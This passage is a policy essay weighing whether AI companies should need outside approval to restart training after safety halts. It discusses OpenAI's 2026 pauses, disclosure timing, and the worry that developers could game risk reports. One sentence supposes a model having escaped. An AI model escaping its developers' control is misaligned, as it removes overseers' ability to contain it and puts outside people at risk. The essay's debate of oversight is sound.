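One argument for fast internal decisions is that a company's own engineers know its systems best and can decide within days. Altman has argued that companies can start giving the public more confidence without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. If companies published their halts, conditions and evidence promptly, outsiders could challenge a bad decision while there was still time to reverse it.

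Requiring outside approval for restarts may also make companies less ambitious about safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet only the government's minimum. He was discussing shutdown orders, but a required restart test could have the same effect. A company might also pause less often if it needed permission to end each pause. Both of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were voluntary, and a slow outside review might have made the company more reluctant to start the second.

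Supporters of outside approval point out that a company takes a risk on other people's behalf when it restarts. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Disclosure helps only if it comes early enough for critics to influence the decision, and OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days late, when they no longer could.

Approval by an outside agency is not necessarily independent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory testing and audits but doubts they would be effective, because a developer could game its risk reports. If an agency relied on those reports, its approval would mostly add delay, so the agency would need its own access to the model and the logs.

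Requiring outside approval for every restart seems impractical. OpenAI cleared its research jobs one at a time after the Hugging Face attack, and an agency that had to approve each one would either delay harmless work or approve jobs without reviewing them. The case for outside approval is much stronger after a model has escaped or reached a critical capability, because a mistake could then do serious harm outside the company. For smaller halts, an internal decision with disclosure within a few days is probably enough. An outside evaluator should decide which kind of halt it is, because the company would have a reason to call every incident small. Companies that report their own halts could get a shorter review, so that stopping early delays them less.

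Until Congress gives an agency authority to license training runs, outside approval would require a developer to promise by contract not to restart without an evaluator's agreement. OpenAI's November agreements with its evaluators do not include such a promise.
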